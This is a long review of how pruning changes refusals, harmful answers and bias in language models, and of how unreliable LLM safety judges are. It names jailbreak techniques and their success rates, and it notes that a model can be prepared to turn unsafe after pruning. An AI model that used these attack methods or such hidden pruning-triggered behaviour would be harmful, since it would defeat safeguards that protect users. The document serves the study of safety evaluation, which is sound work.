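Pruned models sometimes write nonsense, and a judge with only two labels has to give it one of them. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using three labels. They used Wanda to prune LLaVA-13B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and gave it 420 harmful inputs combining text and images. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it made sense.

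| Weights removed | Coherent refusals | Incoherent answers | Coherent harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

After half the weights were removed, refusals nearly halved and the harmful share of coherent answers rose from 61% to 72%. A judge that treats incoherent text as safe would still make the pruned model seem safer, because the harmful rate across all answers fell from 61.0% to 56.1%. A keyword judge could make it seem less safe, because it would count any incoherent answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. If none of the incoherent answers contained such a phrase, the reported rate would be 78%.

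The same two-label problem has occurred in text-only evaluations. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that flagged answers as harmful when they contained only an end-of-text marker or an unknown-token placeholder. The researchers using that judge filtered those answers out.

### Checking judges against people

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared several ways of compressing language models, including pruning, and checked their two judges by hand. They labelled 100 answers per judge, spread over the subtasks that each judge scored. GPT-4o, which scored truthfulness, stereotypes and ethics, matched the human label 97% of the time. A smaller classifier that detects harmful responses matched it 91% of the time, but its accuracy varied by subtask:

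| Subtask | Answers checked | Agreement with human label |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to misuse the model | 13 | 100% |
| Explicit ethics | 13 | 100% |
| Stereotypes | 12 | 100% |
| Privacy | 12 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 13 | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 12 | 91.7% |
| Needless refusals | 12 | 83.3% |
| Adversarial requests ("jailbreaks") | 13 | 61.5% |

The low figure is for the subtask that matters most to an attack success rate. It is based on only 13 answers, and the classifier judged eight of them correctly, so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 82% (calculated for this reference). Von Rad and colleagues attribute the errors to unusual formatting. Some adversarial requests ask for answers without punctuation or with digits in place of letters, and the classifier flagged a refusal written with these digits as harmful. It also labeled some harmful answers in unusual formats as safe.

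Their published jailbreak scores also need checking because the table may contain errors. The unpruned Llama and Qwen models both score 86.97, and three differently pruned versions of Llama all score 90.97. Such exact matches are unlikely in a test with 1,300 requests.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, ran a larger audit. They studied reasoning models that developers had compressed mostly by shortening their reasoning, without removing weights. The models answered HarmBench requests under greedy decoding, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The researchers compared 513 of the safety judgments with human labels:

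| | Human label: harmful | Human label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: harmful | 175 | 30 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 20 | 288 |

The labels agree in 463 cases, or 90.25%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the two judges assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as it was used here, they would agree 52.4% of the time, so kappa is 0.795. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all answers are safe, because a judge that labelled every answer safe would then agree with people almost every time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason. It also reports that judges recognise violent content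 more reliably than unsafe financial advice.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about automatic judges, based on 6,642 human labels. The researchers used five methods, from plain requests to optimised attacks, to elicit answers to 100 HarmBench requests from four open-weight models. Human labellers considered 1,437 of the labelled answers harmful. On a balanced subset, where half the answers were harmful, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. For some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem.

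However, these cases were hard by design, because the researchers labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge classifies correctly. Accuracy over all answers would be higher, as the audit by Zeng and colleagues suggests, but a small difference between two prunings may depend entirely on the hard cases.

### Why using the same judge is not enough

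Von Rad and colleagues argue that judge errors do less damage to comparisons between models, because the same judge scores them all. This holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on each model's answers. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as

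$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, two models both answer harmfully half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, but the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. The judge must therefore flag 76% of harmful answers and 16% of safe ones from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second. Pruning could easily cause such a difference in the judge's errors, since it can change the formatting, length and fluency of a model's answers.

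The formula also shows that false alarms dominate the measured rate when harm is rare. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged 89.7% of harmful answers and 9.4% of safe ones. If those rates held for a model that answers harmfully 2% of the time, the measured rate would be 11.0%. If pruning then halved the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only to 10.2%. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower for a model that mostly gives plain refusals, but the evaluator can't know how much lower without labelling some of the model's answers.

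### What a run of clean answers proves

Suppose a model gives $n$ answers and none is harmful. If each answer is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a judge finds no harmful answers in a random sample of n, the 95% upper limit on the harmful rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred clean answers are therefore compatible with a harmful rate of 3%, and an evaluator needs 30,000 clean answers to lower the limit to one in 10,000. If the judge catches only 90% of harmful answers, the limit for a hundred clean ones rises to 3.3%.

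If an evaluator samples a hundred random answers to one request, the limit applies only to that request. If she samples one answer to each of a hundred randomly chosen requests, the limit applies to the average over the population they came from, though a few requests in that population could still produce harm every time. A hundred greedy answers to one request count as a single trial because they are all identical.

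Testing only one answer per request can miss many harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares greedy decoding with 10,000 random samples for each of 313 harmful requests, without any attack. Under greedy decoding, all but one of the models answered fewer than 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer was 6 to 60 times higher, depending on the model. A Llama model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

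Such counts require a very accurate judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, it would flag at least one answer to almost every request after 10,000 samples. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds this problem in an attack that tries many variants of a request and keeps the answer a judge rates most harmful. The attack seemed to be the most successful of those compared, but it had the lowest success rate after correction for false alarms.

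*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that when greedy decoding gave a harmless answer without refusing, random sampling rarely produced a harmful one, even at a temperature of 2. Refusals were less stable. 43% of samples departed from the greedy refusal within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began with a known refusal phrase. A keyword judge could count some of these as successful attacks even if the model still declined in other words.

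### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity). The judge errors above violate measurement validity.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The attack with the 89% rate had 392 tries at each request, while the other was scored on a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. To show the effect of repetition alone, they sent 160 unaltered requests to the 7-billion-parameter version 50 times each at a temperature of 2. For 83% of the requests, the judge classified at least one answer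 as harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each, though it used a different judge.

An original and a pruned model can therefore be meaningfully compared only if both get the same requests, settings and number of tries. Even then, the same average success rate can mean different things at different temperatures. In another experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the average success rate per try stayed near 20% over most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. Pruning might spread out the probabilities in a similar way. A single-try test would then show no change, even though users who kept trying would get harmful answers to more requests.

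### Correcting the rate

Harmful-continuation loss avoids the errors of sampling and judging but measures something else. Generated answers are a noisy and often biased measure of the behaviour that the evaluator cares about, and she can estimate the bias. If she labels a random sample of each model's answers by hand, she can estimate the judge's error rates and solve the formula above for the true rate:

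$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

An evaluator has to correct for the judge's errors separately for the original and the pruned model, and the correction becomes unstable if the judge is close to guessing. No similar correction is available for the loss, because no known formula converts a rise in loss into a fall in harmful answers.

Agreement between the loss and a judge also doesn't prove that a pruned model is safer, because heavy damage can both raise the loss and produce nonsense that the judge counts as safe. The half-pruned LLaVA would probably have looked safer by both measures, although it refused far less often. Evaluators who compare the two measures should therefore also report the share of incoherent answers and the harmful rate among the coherent ones.

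## What does ordinary compression do to safety, and would this loss show it?

Most people who prune a model want it to run on cheaper hardware, but pruning may also unintentionally change how the model handles harmful requests.

### How the methods choose weights

Ordinary pruning methods give every weight a score and zero the weights with the lowest scores. The share of weights removed is the sparsity. Magnitude pruning uses only a weight's size, while Wanda also uses the strength of its input, which it measures on a few hundred sample texts called calibration data. SparseGPT also allows for overlap between inputs:

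$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\left[(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight on input $j$, $X$ contains the layer's inputs on the calibration texts, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If the other inputs carry nearly the same information as input $j$, the denominator is large and the weight gets a low score, because the other weights can compensate for its removal. After zeroing a block of weights, SparseGPT adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output close to what it was. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that if the inputs don't overlap, the SparseGPT score is roughly the square of Wanda's.

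All three methods can also prune in a fixed pattern. In 2:4 pruning, two of every four consecutive weights become zero. The pruned model runs faster on suitable hardware, but the pattern restricts which weights each method can keep.

None of these scores accounts for refusals. If the calibration texts contain no harmful requests, a weight that matters only for refusing may look useless. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* compares two calibration sets for Wanda on Llama 2 7B Chat at 50% sparsity. When harmful requests carried an adversarial suffix, the attack success rate was 9% for the unpruned model, 13% after pruning with refused harmful requests as calibration data, and 24% after pruning with ordinary instructions. Without the suffix, Wanda raised the rate from 16% to 17% with either set, while magnitude pruning raised it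 to 60%. These rates come from keyword matching, so garbled answers may account for part of the 60%.

Pruning can do less damage to safety if it spares the parts of a model involved in refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* describes a method that does this, and reports refusal rates up to 50% higher than those of a comparable method that uses the same amount of compute.

### Two studies from 2024

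In an early study, *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found that pruning could make models safer. They wrote 225 harmful tasks, placed each one inside ten adversarial prompts (jailbreaks), and pruned the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models with Wanda. Llama 2 Chat, the safest model before pruning, improved most. Its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which refused least often before pruning, hardly changed. Llama 2 Chat refused most often at 20% sparsity, but at 30% it did worse than the unpruned model.

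Garbled output doesn't explain the improvement, because the judge counted irrelevant or inadequate attempts as successful jailbreaks. Other tests in the paper are less convincing. When the researchers put requests from AdvBench, a public collection, into the same jailbreaks, Llama 2's refusals rose only from 5,699 to 5,706 out of 5,720. An automated attack succeeded on four of ten requests against the unpruned model, none at 30% sparsity and four at 40%. Hasan and colleagues treat the result at 30% as statistically significant (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives 0.09 (calculated for this reference).

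Hasan and colleagues also measured the perplexity of harmful prompts. When a bare harmful task had the same perplexity under the original and the pruned Llama 2, the same task inside a jailbreak had higher perplexity under the pruned model. They take this as a sign that pruning makes the model more sensitive to unnatural prompts. They didn't measure the perplexity of the model's answers, so the result doesn't show whether harmful answers became less likely. They also tested only the version with 20% sparsity, so it's unclear whether the effect reverses at 30%, as the refusals did. Perplexity on Wikipedia text doesn't show that reversal, because it rises steadily with sparsity, from 6.94 to 7.02, 7.16 and 7.26.

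Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, found that the effect of pruning depends on the kind of harm. They pruned Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a fine-tuned version of it, by 10% to 60%. As pruning got heavier, classifiers found less toxic and disrespectful text in the models' output. With magnitude pruning, both scores fell almost to zero, but by then the output was no longer recognisable as language, and the classifiers labelled it harmless. Loss on harmful continuations would probably have made these models look safe too, because a model that can no longer produce language tends to have a high loss on any text. On questions that test for stereotypes about social groups, the models' bias stayed the same or grew, except under magnitude pruning, where it followed no clear pattern.

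### What happened to refusals

The clearest figures on sparsity come from Egashira and colleagues, who collected them as a baseline for another experiment. They pruned ordinary chat models in seven ways, sent each version 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Pruning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
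|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Wanda, 20% | 9.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 25.0 | 18.7 | 17.0 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 21.7 |

At 20% sparsity, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. At 50%, harmful answers roughly doubled or tripled in Qwen and Llama but hardly increased in OLMo. The 2:4 pattern also removes half the weights, but it did far more damage, including to OLMo. Needless refusals increased too. After 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, OLMo refused 8.7% of harmless requests, up from 2.5%. The pruned model had become worse at telling which requests to refuse.

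Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, applied lighter magnitude pruning, at 10% and 20% sparsity, to six models small enough for phones or workstations. They sent each version the same 100 harmful prompts, with no jailbreak, and report how many prompts lost their refusal and how many changed outcome in either direction. The number that gained a refusal, calculated for this reference, is the second count minus the first.

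| Model | Lost at 10% | Gained at 10% | Lost at 20% | Gained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| All six | 28 | 35 | 44 | 40 |

Li and colleagues conclude that pruning severely destabilises safety training. The pruned models did stop refusing some requests that the original model had declined, but they began refusing others, so the total number of refusals barely changed. It rose by seven out of 600 at 10% sparsity and fell by four at 20%. Some of the changes may be only in wording, because the detector read at most 64 tokens and counted any answer containing a word such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, even if the answer went on to help.

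Two prunings can look identical by ordinary perplexity and still differ in safety. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, modified SparseGPT to reduce stereotyping. They calibrated it on pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they mention, with inputs $X_0$ and $X_1$, and replaced $XX^\top$ in the score with

$$X_0X_0^\top + X_1X_1^\top + 2(X_0 - X_1)(X_0 - X_1)^\top$$

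The last term penalises pruning that changes how differently the layer treats the two sentences. With one in four weights removed, perplexity on Wikipedia text was almost the same for both methods (in Llama 3.1 8B, 8.17 for standard SparseGPT and 8.19 for the modified version). But models pruned with the modified version gave fewer unsafe answers to HarmBench requests: 19.0% instead of 26.5% for Llama, 42.5% instead of 51.0% for Vicuna and 2.5% instead of 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

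The rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each model was tested on about 200 requests. With that few, any one of the gaps could be due to chance, though all three favour the same method. Proskurina and colleagues don't report unsafe rates for the unpruned models, so their figures can't show whether pruning itself made the models less safe.

### What happened to stereotyping

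Perplexity was an even worse guide to stereotyping. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, gave three chat models 12,148 questions from a benchmark called BBQ. Each question describes people from different social groups without enough information to answer, so the right choice is that nobody can tell. Guessing would pick the stereotyped answer about a third of the time. These are the results for Wanda at 50% sparsity:

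| Model | Perplexity, before and after | Stereotyped answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.37 → 4.52 | 28.2% → 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 4.44 → 5.66 | 14.9% → 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.94 → 13.10 | 6.5% → 6.5% |

Rath and Maliakkal argue that Wanda is dangerous because bias grows while perplexity stays good, but at this sparsity only Mistral fits that description. Its stereotyped answers nearly doubled while its perplexity rose by 3.5%, the smallest increase of the three models. Gemma's perplexity rose by almost half, with no change in its share of stereotyped answers. At 70% sparsity, stereotyping had increased in all three models, but perplexity had also risen by between 63% and 657%, so a developer who checked it would have noticed a problem. Gemma's share of stereotyped answers at that level, 33.2%, is also what guessing would produce.

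One of Proskurina and colleagues' bias tests is closer to harmful-continuation loss because it scores fixed texts. CrowS-Pairs pairs a stereotyped sentence with one that isn't, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely, ideally 50%. After 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, Qwen2.5-7B's score improved slightly, from 60.8% to 57.6%. But its share of correct "can't tell" answers fell from 86.3% to 64.1% on BBQ and from 73.2% to 28.5% on UnQover, a similar benchmark. An evaluator who scored only the fixed sentences would have reported less bias after pruning. In BBQ and UnQover the model chose from a list of answers, so the comparison doesn't cover free writing.

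### Why the results differ

Differences in sparsity explain much of the disagreement about refusals. Hasan and colleagues found an improvement after pruning 20% of the weights in the attention layers alone. These layers hold about a third of the weights in each transformer block of Llama 2 7B, so the pruning removed less than 7% of the block's weights. The studies that found large increases in harmful answers removed half of the weights throughout the model.

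Model size explains less. In tests by Li and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter Llama changed its response to 24 prompts at 20% sparsity, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama changed its response to 11. But Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, was the most stable of the six models.

The safety of the original model matters too, and Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, offer a possible reason. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including with Wanda and SparseGPT, and recorded which of 16 tasks failed first. For each task, they measured the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one in log-probability before any damage. Tasks with smaller leads tended to fail earlier in every model, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. They studied short factual and reasoning answers, not refusals. If refusals behave the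 same way, models that only narrowly prefer refusing will stop refusing first. That would fit OLMo, which gave the fewest harmful answers before pruning and changed least at 50% sparsity. However, its harmful answers rose sharply under 2:4 pruning, so the safety of the original model offers only limited protection.

Two tests for the same kind of harm can lead to opposite conclusions. When Proskurina and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's weights with Wanda, the share of correct answers rose from 30.1% to 42.0% on UnQover but fell from 76.4% to 68.2% on BBQ. Judge errors also add noise, particularly on jailbreaks, as the hand checks in *UNICOMP* showed.

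Results for pruning may not carry over to other forms of compression. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) reports that some compressed models with nearly unchanged perplexity invented steps when carrying out written procedures. At equal perplexity, low-rank compression, which replaces large weight matrices with products of smaller ones, caused this failure and pruning did not. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization, which stores weights less precisely, can also weaken the safety of Llama 2 7B Chat while barely reducing its usefulness.

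### When the refusal loses more than the harmful answer

General damage from pruning can raise a model's loss on harmful answers even while its behaviour gets worse. Two groups applied 2:4 pruning to Qwen2.5-7B with SparseGPT, using different calibration texts. Proskurina and colleagues found that perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.14 to 15.89, a loss increase of 0.80 nats per token. Egashira and colleagues found that harmful answers rose from 7.7% to 25.0%. Neither group measured the loss on harmful answers, but a model that has become so much worse at predicting Wikipedia has probably become worse at predicting harmful answers too. If so, the pruned model would have looked safer by harmful-continuation loss even though its rate of harmful answers had more than tripled.

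Both changes can happen together because a model's choice of answer depends on the relative probabilities of the alternatives, whereas the loss measures the probability of one text on its own. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) likewise notes that, on multiple-choice tests, compression can make every option less likely without changing their order, or it can lower the probability of some options more than others. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy in compressed models accordingly ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another.

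The following case is invented, and its application to refusals is an inference. Suppose the prompt again asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and pruning changes only the probabilities of the first token:

| First token | Before | After | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I can't help with that") | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| "Wait" (as in "Wait until they leave") | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
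| All others together, each below 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.45 | – |

The harmful answer has become less likely, so its loss has risen. But the refusal's probability has fallen much more, so under greedy decoding the model now starts with "Wait" and complies with a request it used to refuse. Random sampling can also make the model comply more often if the software first discards improbable tokens, as it commonly does. With a cutoff of 0.02, the chance of starting with "Wait" rises from 37% to 55%. Without a cutoff, it falls from 35% to 30%, and the model would comply more often only if some of the other tokens also led to harmful answers.

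Write $r$ for the refusal and $h$ for the harmful answer, $p$ and $q$ for their probabilities before and after pruning, and $\Delta$ for the rise in total loss on each. Then

$$\log\frac{q(h)}{q(r)} = \log\frac{p(h)}{p(r)} + \Delta_r - \Delta_h$$

The harmful answer becomes more likely relative to the refusal whenever $\Delta_r$ is larger than $\Delta_h$, even if both are positive. It becomes more likely than the refusal once $\Delta_r - \Delta_h$ exceeds the refusal's original lead, $\log p(r) - \log p(h)$. In the example, the lead is 0.54 nats and the difference is 0.72. If the model had started with probabilities of 0.99 for "I" and 0.005 for "Wait", the lead would have been 5.3 nats, and the same changes in loss would have left the refusal far more likely. Harmful-continuation loss measures only $\Delta_h$. The margin between safe and harmful answers would show the shift, provided the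 evaluator's refusal resembles the ones the model writes.

No study of ordinary pruning discussed here reports the loss on refusals, the loss on harmful answers and what the pruned models wrote together. Si and colleagues measured all three, but they targeted their pruning at unsafe behaviour, and the loss on refusals fell. Belo and colleagues compared perplexity on safe and harmful answers with a judge's verdicts, but they edited activations rather than removing weights.

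Li and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token's probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. They interpret a rise in entropy as a less certain refusal. But at 20% sparsity, the small Llama lost 14 refusals while its entropy fell by 0.03, and Gemma lost two while its entropy rose by 0.09. Across the twelve pruned versions, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the number of lost refusals is −0.42 (calculated for this reference). Entropy does not distinguish a high probability of refusing from a high probability of complying.

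The prunings tested by Egashira and colleagues would suit the missing experiment well, because their harmful-answer rates range from 2.3% to 29.3%. Someone would need to compute both losses for each pruned version and check which loss, or combination of the two, ranks the versions as the judge did. They would have to measure the losses on the pruned models themselves, because the same researchers showed that someone can prepare a model to behave well before pruning and badly after it.

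## What happens when the loss selects the weights to prune?

Ordinary pruning methods choose weights without measuring how well the model predicts harmful answers. Targeted pruning can use the loss on harmful continuations to find and remove the weights that most help the model predict them. Once this loss has guided the pruning, it is no longer a neutral test of the pruned model.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) call their version of this method B-TAP in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (the title differs between versions). The pruned models mentioned in earlier sections are theirs. They use pruning to study how models produce harmful text and do not propose it as a finished safety measure.

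### How B-TAP scores a weight

The harmful answers come from a copy of each model with refusals disabled. Orgad and colleagues had each copy answer 512 requests from AdvBench, used 412 of the answers to choose weights and kept 100 for validation. Each weight $W$ then gets a score based on the total loss $L$ on a harmful answer, averaged over the 412 answers:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

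The gradient $\partial L/\partial W$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss changes by roughly $-W$ times the gradient, which is the score with its sign reversed. For example, a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −3 has a score of −0.6, so zeroing it should raise the loss on harmful answers by about 0.6. The model uses this weight to produce harmful text, and B-TAP marks it for removal. If the gradient were 3, the score would be 0.6 and zeroing the weight should lower the loss by about 0.6, making harmful answers more likely.

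An earlier version of this score dropped the sign, so these two weights ranked as equally good candidates for removal. But the sign matters. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights with large positive scores instead, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%.

Some weights that help with harmful answers also help with other tasks. To protect those, B-TAP also scores weights on 412 harmless instructions and their answers. It ignores the sign this time, because a weight with a large effect in either direction may be important. It removes only weights that rank near the top for harmful answers but not for harmless ones. For Llama, the candidates for removal were the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers, and the protected weights were the top 0.07% for harmless ones. B-TAP removes about 0.0005% to 0.001% of weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

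The score is only an approximation because it is calculated for each weight separately, as if the loss changed linearly as the weight shrank to zero. Two weights that can substitute for each other may both look dispensable, even though removing both would do damage.

The loss also differs slightly from the one a user's request would produce. Chat models normally see special markers around each turn of a conversation, but Orgad and colleagues left them out while scoring. They found that B-TAP worked much better this way, perhaps because scoring with the markers picks out weights that process them.

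### Why a rise in loss is weak evidence here

B-TAP uses an approximation to choose weights whose removal should raise the loss on 412 particular answers, then removes them. If the loss on those answers rises, the approximation worked. But the loss would rise whether or not the pruning was useful, so the rise is not independent evidence that the model became safer.

The loss on the 412 answers could rise even if no weight had any consistent effect on harmful answers. Suppose the scores were pure noise with a normal distribution. The lowest 0.001% would still lie more than 4.2 standard deviations below zero. Zeroing those weights would raise the loss on the 412 answers but, on average, would not change the loss on new ones. This kind of overfitting could easily occur, because there are 8 billion weights to choose from and roughly 100 to 200 are removed for every answer in the selection set.

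Measuring the loss on new harmful answers would rule out pure noise as the explanation for the rise in loss. But if the new answers also came from the copy with disabled refusals, the rise could still reflect only a change in style.

Orgad and colleagues therefore relied on generated text. They ranked the weights by the loss, but also used generated text to help decide how many to remove. Among the settings where a judge scored the harmfulness of answers to the 100 validation requests below 0.1, they chose the one with the best accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

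### What the pruned models wrote

The main test used 150 requests from another collection, HEx-PHI, covering adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. A StrongREJECT classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows average scores before and after pruning. The row with many harmful examples uses HarmBench requests and takes the worst of three attempts at each.

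| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.026 → 0.004 | 0.088 → 0.011 | 0.095 → 0.013 |
| Translation plus role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Automatically optimised suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Many harmful examples in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Further training on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
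| Refusals disabled, opening supplied | 0.67 → 0.35 | after: 0.13 | after: 0.46 |

Pruning reduced harmfulness wherever the table allows a comparison, often by more than 90%, but the remaining harm depends heavily on the condition. The pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen looks almost perfectly safe on plain requests, yet scores 0.46 when an attacker disables refusals and supplies the start of the answer. The pruned Llama is also vulnerable when the prompt contains many harmful examples. With 16 examples, it scored slightly higher than the original (0.245 against 0.218), though the difference could be noise. A loss measured on harmful answers to bare requests would not reveal this vulnerability, because the examples change the context from which the model predicts.

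Scores on generated answers can also be too favourable if the requests come from the collection used for selection. The next table compares scores under the hardest condition. The AdvBench figures are for the validation requests, at the best setting that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by no more than five points.

| Model | AdvBench, unpruned | AdvBench, pruned | HEx-PHI, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
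| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Pruning seems to have removed nearly all the harm from the largest model on AdvBench, but most of it may remain on HEx-PHI. This is not a clean measurement of overfitting, because the pruning settings may differ between the two columns and taking the best of several settings makes the AdvBench figures look better. Still, pruning looked much more effective on the validation set than on requests from elsewhere, even though the validation answers were new text scored by a judge. A loss on the answers used to select the weights would be even less reliable.

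### Transfer and controls

Orgad and colleagues tested whether B-TAP only makes particular texts unlikely, in which case pruning weights chosen with one kind of harm should do little to reduce another. They chose weights using a single category, such as malware, after removing requests that also belonged to the category they planned to test. (A request for malware that steals personal data involves both malware and privacy.) Pruning with any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. The sets of selected weights also overlapped more with each other than with a set chosen from answers to trivia questions. These results are the main support for the idea that harmful answers depend on something shared in the network.

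The sharing has limits. Training a model on narrow bad advice, such as medical or investment advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Using B-TAP on bad advice to choose which weights to prune reduced this misalignment, usually even when that advice came from a different field than the training advice. Pruning weights chosen from harmful answers to harmful requests helped only occasionally.

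Two controls test whether the choice of weights matters. In the first, the researchers removed random weights, matching the selected weights' number in each part of the network and their distribution of sizes. They repeated this with three random draws, and harmfulness and general ability stayed essentially unchanged each time. This control is an easy test to pass, because most individual weights hardly matter.

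In the second, stricter control, the researchers kept the highest-ranked weights and pruned the same number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less than pruning the highest-ranked weights. The gap grew with the strength of the attack and was larger in the Qwen models. In Llama, pruning the next-ranked weights also did more damage to instruction following. So the ranking is informative about behaviour, at least near the top.

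They also tried B-TAP on factual knowledge, using the models' answers to trivia questions to choose the weights. Accuracy and harmfulness then fell roughly in proportion to each other in all three models. Evidently, the method can't remove every ability without side effects.

B-TAP also works better on some models than on others. With refusals disabled and an opening supplied, and with at most five points of TriviaQA accuracy lost, pruning cut harmfulness on the validation requests by 82% in the chat version of Llama and 95% in the smaller Qwen. The reduction was only 12% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. In OLMo 3 7B, it was 39% for the version trained on example answers and 83% for the later version that had also had preference training. B-TAP targets the loss on harmful answers in the same way each time, but how much this changes behaviour depends on how the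 developers trained the model.

Refusal is part of the explanation. When the researchers supplied only an opening, larger reductions in harm tended to come with larger increases in refusals (a correlation of 0.66). But refusal can't be the whole explanation, since the best results held with refusals disabled.

### The cost to harmless answers

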